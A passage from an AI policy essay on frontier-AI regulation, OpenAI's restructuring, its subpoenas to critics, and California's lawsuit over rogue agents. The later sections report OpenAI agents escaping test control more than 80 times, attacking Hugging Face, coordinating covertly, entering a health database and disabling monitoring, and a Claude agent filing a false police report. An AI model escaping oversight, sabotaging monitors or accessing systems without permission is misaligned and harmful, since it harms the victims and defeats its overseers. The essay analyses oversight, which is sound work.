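Legislators could also impose requirements that go out of date less quickly. The audit clause in SB 53 contained no technical threshold, and a rule requiring companies to give notice before weakening a commitment wouldn't contain one either. Either would have answered part of Gallagher's complaint without causing the problem that worries Ball. But audits alone would not fix an empty framework. Ball is listed as a contributor to AVERI's plan, which suggests that he sees a place for outside checks, although its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

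### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, have proposed another way to keep rules flexible without letting companies write their own. In their "regulatory market", the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of one that fails.

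In Heron's case, the government might limit how much a model may increase a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. One regulator might require a trial with 400 volunteers, while another might develop an automated test that gives equally reliable results in a week. Legislators would not have to choose between them, and Heron's developer could meet the requirement with a 40-person trial only if a regulator was willing to risk its licence by accepting the result.

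Developers may choose the most lenient regulator, and competition could create the same pressure that compromised the auditors in Gujarat. The government would have to catch lax regulators without waiting for a catastrophe, because if none happened for five years, even regulators that had just been lucky would look successful. Officials would need to test some models themselves, using expertise that the scheme was partly meant to let them buy from others. Clark also co-founded a company that such a system would regulate.

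SB 813 has a similar structure, with private bodies operating under state approval. But the bill would encourage developers to seek certification by offering them legal protection, whereas Hadfield and Clark would make regulation compulsory.

Gallagher discusses their proposal alongside American accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. Because accounting has a single main rule-maker, companies can't switch to one with easier rules, but a single body might be slower to adopt new tests. No equivalent of either system yet exists for frontier AI.

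### Did the institutes cause these laws?

The clearest evidence of influence concerns the expert report that Newsom commissioned. Wiener added SB 53's main duties within weeks of the report's publication, and the Assembly committee quoted it at length and identified amendments that carried out its recommendations. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also concludes that SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. But the experts were mostly academics working at the governor's request, so their success doesn't show that independent institutes had the same influence.

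The legislature's analysis lists Encode and the two other sponsors as the bill's source, so they clearly helped to bring it about. The analysis doesn't show which clauses they wrote or whether Wiener would have introduced something similar without them. He had already carried SB 1047, so he did not need persuading that frontier AI should be regulated.

The evidence that research institutes influenced the law is mostly indirect. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, companies adopted it, and California made it compulsory. This is good evidence that METR shaped the form of the law, because SB 53 depends on a kind of document that hardly existed before. GovAI's survey and the compliance-review proposal by Homewood and colleagues are harder to link to any clause. SB 1047 had included third-party audits a year before that proposal appeared, so California can't have taken the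 idea from it.

Institutes also had direct contact with the people shaping the rules. Bullock and Arnold (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, writing in a personal capacity, sent California's expert group comments on whistleblower protections, titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The group's draft already covered the subject, so their comments may have improved the recommendation but did not originate it. In Europe, Marta Ziosi, one of the researchers behind the compliance-review proposal, also had a role in the EU's code of practice. Ideas could have passed between researchers and rule-makers through her, but her two roles are not evidence that any particular idea did.

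Newsom's veto and the industry's opposition explain SB 53's strictness better than the institutes' work does. The veto ended the attempt to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, and the legislature removed the audits and cut the fines to satisfy opponents. Anthropic appears as a supporter in the committee's September summary but not in its July one, so it may have been willing to endorse only the milder version. Gallagher argues that no bill could have passed unless it built on what the industry was already doing. The committee's analyses record what changed, but rarely who changed a legislator's mind. Successive drafts and correspondence from Wiener's office could show who asked for each clause to be added or removed.

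## Complaints, subpoenas and lawsuits

Watchdogs and evaluators can only ask a company for documents. A state attorney general can force a company to hand them over, and so can a party to a lawsuit, including an AI company. Outside groups have therefore taken complaints about OpenAI to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and to the US tax authority. Bonta sued the company in November 2026.

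### The contest over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. California's attorney general enforces the rule that a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, so opponents of the plan could petition that office.

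In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic leaders sent Bonta a 29-page petition. According to techyes' *A new petition against openai has been filed to the california ag*, they urged him to investigate the restructuring and accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable obligations. They argued that private interests, particularly Microsoft, were profiting from something OpenAI had promised as a public good. In a separate open letter that month, former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, to keep the nonprofit in control.

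The Midas Project also complained to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Federal law forbids a charity from letting insiders take a share of its earnings, and the IRS can penalise the insiders or withdraw the charity's tax exemption. But tax records are confidential, so the IRS generally can't tell complainants whether it has opened an examination.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, when Bonta said he had "secured concessions". He listed three in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025): OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety, and stay in California.

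| What the groups wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| An investigation of the restructuring | Bonta investigated both the original plan and the revised one |
| Continued control by the nonprofit | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Limits on private profit | Investors received ordinary shares with no cap; Microsoft got about 27% of the company and the Foundation about 26% |

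Bonta's agreement with OpenAI set more specific safety conditions than his statement did. When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require protections and halt the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but doesn't sit on that board.

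The groups deserve some of the credit for the Foundation's control, though they lost on private profit. OpenAI said it made the decision about control in May after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The groups have a weaker claim to having started the investigation. Bonta said in October 2025 that it had lasted a year and a half, so it began well before the April petition.

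The conditions changed who could stop a release and what the directors had to consider, but gave the public no way to check whether the directors complied. Outsiders would still have to rely on OpenAI, Kolter's committee or the attorney general to disclose whether the committee had ever delayed a model.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

While the groups were lobbying Bonta, OpenAI was defending a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission. In American civil cases, a party's lawyers can subpoena an outsider without asking a judge. The recipient must comply or object, and a judge usually gets involved only if the two sides can't agree. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, by NBC News' count. They included Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped lead the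 coalition behind the petition.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, wrote on social media in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time to deliver a subpoena from OpenAI. The company asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and for material about SB 53, which the legislature had been debating. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project wrote that OpenAI had demanded a list of everyone his group had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

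OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was coordinating them. Calvin and Johnston said Musk did not fund their groups.

Kwon's explanation justifies some of the questions. Encode had chosen to intervene in the case, so OpenAI could reasonably ask whether the supposedly independent group was working with Musk. But a question about Encode's donors and its contacts with Musk would have covered that. If OpenAI could demand messages about legislation because they might contain evidence of coordination, it could demand almost anything on the same grounds.

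The demands were expensive for small groups, which needed lawyers to respond even if they handed over no documents. Johnston said that insurers had also refused to cover the Midas Project because of its dispute with OpenAI. A list of his contacts would have identified any current or former employees who had spoken to him in confidence, and fear of being identified could discourage others from talking to a watchdog.

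Encode objected and did not hand over the documents, according to Calvin. OpenAI would have needed a court order to overcome the objection, and Calvin did not mention one. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

OpenAI's motives remain in dispute. Calvin believed that the company was using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, while Kwon described an ordinary search for evidence. Either way, a company with a large legal budget can use the courts to investigate its watchdogs much more easily than they can do the same to it.

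### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of the month. Such a subpoena lets the state demand information before it decides whether to sue. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Tom's Hardware noted in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* that a subpoena doesn't mean investigators have found a violation.

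Less than seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. Both are central to the structure he had negotiated a year earlier. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

The state makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the second claim, public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California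 argues that unsafe testing isn't valuable enough to society to justify the risk it creates for companies, public bodies and internet users.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He alleges that when OpenAI trains and experiments with new models, it deliberately omits or removes the protections its public models have, so the test environment has to contain whatever the new models do. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

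Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The Midas Project made a similar accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it compared OpenAI's conduct with a published framework. An internal policy may be seen only by the company and, eventually, the court.

Breaking an internal policy isn't necessarily illegal, but it matters to the unfair competition claim because OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. If employees were ignoring the rules meant to ensure this, the assurances were misleading. In the complaint's introduction, Bonta doesn't name the policies or say how OpenAI broke them. He makes his allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but may not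 yet be able to prove.

### What the state is asking for

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test and develop its models safely. He also wants the company to pay civil penalties, return any money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The requested penalty is $2,500 for each defendant for each violation that the state proves. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be:

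80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That sum would be negligible for OpenAI. But the total depends on what counts as a violation, and a court might count each misleading statement, or each person who received one, instead of each incident. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications individually and arrived at a penalty of about $302 million.

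An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost it more than the fine. The judge would have to decide what safe testing requires, but there is no accepted standard for containing an AI agent. A general order to test safely would be nearly as vague as the promises in many frameworks, and a detailed one could soon be out of date. The court could avoid some of this problem by ordering regular outside inspections. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for something similar, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight.

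### More than eighty losses of control

During testing, OpenAI's agents escaped its control more than 80 times, by a count that the company gave Bonta's office and that he cites in the complaint. Bonta uses this figure to support his warning that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", but he doesn't say in the complaint's introduction how many of the 80-plus incidents were already public.

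Bonta was misleading when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The incidents are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as serious as the Hugging Face breach, while others may have involved an agent that only opened a forbidden web page. To judge how worrying the figure is, readers would need to know how OpenAI defined a loss of control, how many tests it ran, how long each incident lasted, and whether OpenAI's monitors caught it.

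Four days before the state filed its suit, four nonprofits sued OpenAI and other developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers to reports that several companies were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of autonomous attacks and similar events. OpenAI gave the state a lower number, but the two don't conflict because OpenAI's figure covered its own losses of control during testing, not all the events under investigation across several companies.

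| Information | How it became known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it on 21 July 2026, after Hugging Face had told the company about the attack |
| The agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board | METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices and reported in August |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health database | News organisations reported it in September |
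| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | OpenAI told the attorney general, who published the figure in November |
| Dates and details of all those incidents | Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide them |

Most of what the public knows about these incidents came from outside the state's investigation. Because OpenAI had agreed to let METR's researchers in, they needed only six days there to find out how the agents had worked together. Bonta had legal power but said he had received little cooperation. The state's main contribution so far has been to publish OpenAI's own count of its losses of control.

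It's unclear from the introduction whether OpenAI disclosed the number in response to a subpoena or in another exchange with the state. The threat of legal action probably encouraged the disclosure, but the figure isn't proof that a subpoena can force a company to hand over internal records.

The state also alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which matches a figure METR had reported in August. In the complaint's introduction, Bonta credits OpenAI and unnamed "third parties" with identifying similar attacks and quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees, but he names no watchdog or evaluator. However, Reuters reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them.

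Bonta also uses OpenAI's publications against it. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites the company's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research it published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Both disclosures were useful to the public, but their use in the lawsuit gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to discourage similar disclosures.

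### The dispute over documents

Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He writes that it answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The messages described selected incidents only in general terms. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

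Two months earlier, on 16 September, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Keeping serious incidents secret would be hard to reconcile with that promise, unless they fell outside the framework or OpenAI was still investigating them. The company may also have had legitimate reasons to remove some details, such as those about unrepaired flaws in other organisations' systems.

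The lawsuit should make it harder for OpenAI to withhold evidence, because the state can now question witnesses under oath and ask a judge to rule on redactions. The state could ask for METR and Redwood's 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring, most of which the public has never seen. It could also interview engineers without asking OpenAI for a list of approved staff.

The public may not see much of this evidence. Companies routinely ask courts to protect trade secrets and security details, and a settlement before trial could leave the most important documents sealed. If Heron's developer had hidden its second biology trial, a state lawyer might find the results within months, but independent biologists who could explain them might wait years to see them.

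### Older laws instead of SB 53

The caption of California's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. Neither of the state's two claims is brought under SB 53, although that law was written for frontier AI companies and Bonta enforces it. He could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on breaches of other laws. By the end of November 2026, no enforcement action under SB 53 against any company was publicly known.

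The older laws have practical advantages. SB 53 provides for fines, but the Unfair Competition Law also lets the state seek a court order and the return of money. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Some cases of a model deceiving its developer can qualify without physical harm, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether the Hugging Face attack met that test could be argued for months, while it is much easier to argue that OpenAI told the public its tests were secure when they weren't.

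Bonta's choice of what to investigate is discouraging for the watchdogs. The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 through its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers for later models. Bonta's office may be looking into those accusations privately, but the investigation it announced followed a real attack on another company. A missing risk tier is easy to prove but, unlike an attack, has no obvious victim.

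The watchdogs' accusations could still be useful in court. If the state wants to show that OpenAI habitually departed from its policies, a public complaint from February would help prove that somebody had warned the company five months before the attack.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to deal with misaligned behaviour by its models, publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying such behaviour. He said the company would continue to engage constructively with the attorney general's office.

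Other companies have had similar problems, and the nonprofits' complaint includes incidents involving Anthropic's Claude, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. But the failure of competitors' safeguards doesn't excuse a company's misleading statement about its own. The comparison might help OpenAI more against the nuisance claim, where it could argue that its testing was at least as careful as the rest of the industry's.

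OpenAI's repairs could also help it in court, because a judge has less reason to order changes the company has already made. The state will presumably respond that, after several months of improvements, OpenAI itself reported in October that agents could disable monitoring. OpenAI could reply that finding and disclosing the problem shows that its improved oversight is working.

Bonta is an elected politician as well as the state's lawyer, so he isn't a neutral judge of this, and some of his language, like the line about 80 incidents, suits a press conference better than a technical assessment. But California also has a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn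 a budget deficit into a surplus.

No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance, and a decision could take a long time. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000 on a public nuisance theory that California courts eventually accepted, but the remaining companies didn't settle until 2019, for $305 million. OpenAI released three major models between June and September 2026, so even a case that took a tenth as long would probably end after the company had replaced the models involved.

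### Other investigations and lawsuits

Other authorities are demanding information. Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that Iowa's attorney general is leading a group of 15 states that want answers from OpenAI about Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. A company has more difficulty giving inconsistent answers if several authorities ask similar questions, though each authority may see only part of the evidence.

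Four nonprofits went further than Bonta on 12 November. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing AI further, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). One of the nonprofits' lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, runs Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

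The nonprofits are also using the Unfair Competition Law, but unlike the state, they must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and they can't collect civil penalties. A group that had to spend money protecting its computers from rogue agents might qualify, but worry about the future of AI isn't enough. If the nonprofits meet the loss requirement, they could demand internal documents from five companies at once, which no watchdog has managed so far.

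All these cases depend on showing that a company broke the law, and the law requires less than good safety practice does. Suppose Heron's developer truthfully reported that its biology trial had only forty volunteers, and that it had treated the inconclusive result as a pass. A prosecutor would have trouble finding a false statement, and nobody would yet have been hurt. An evaluator could say straight away that the trial was too small, but couldn't compel the company to run a bigger one.
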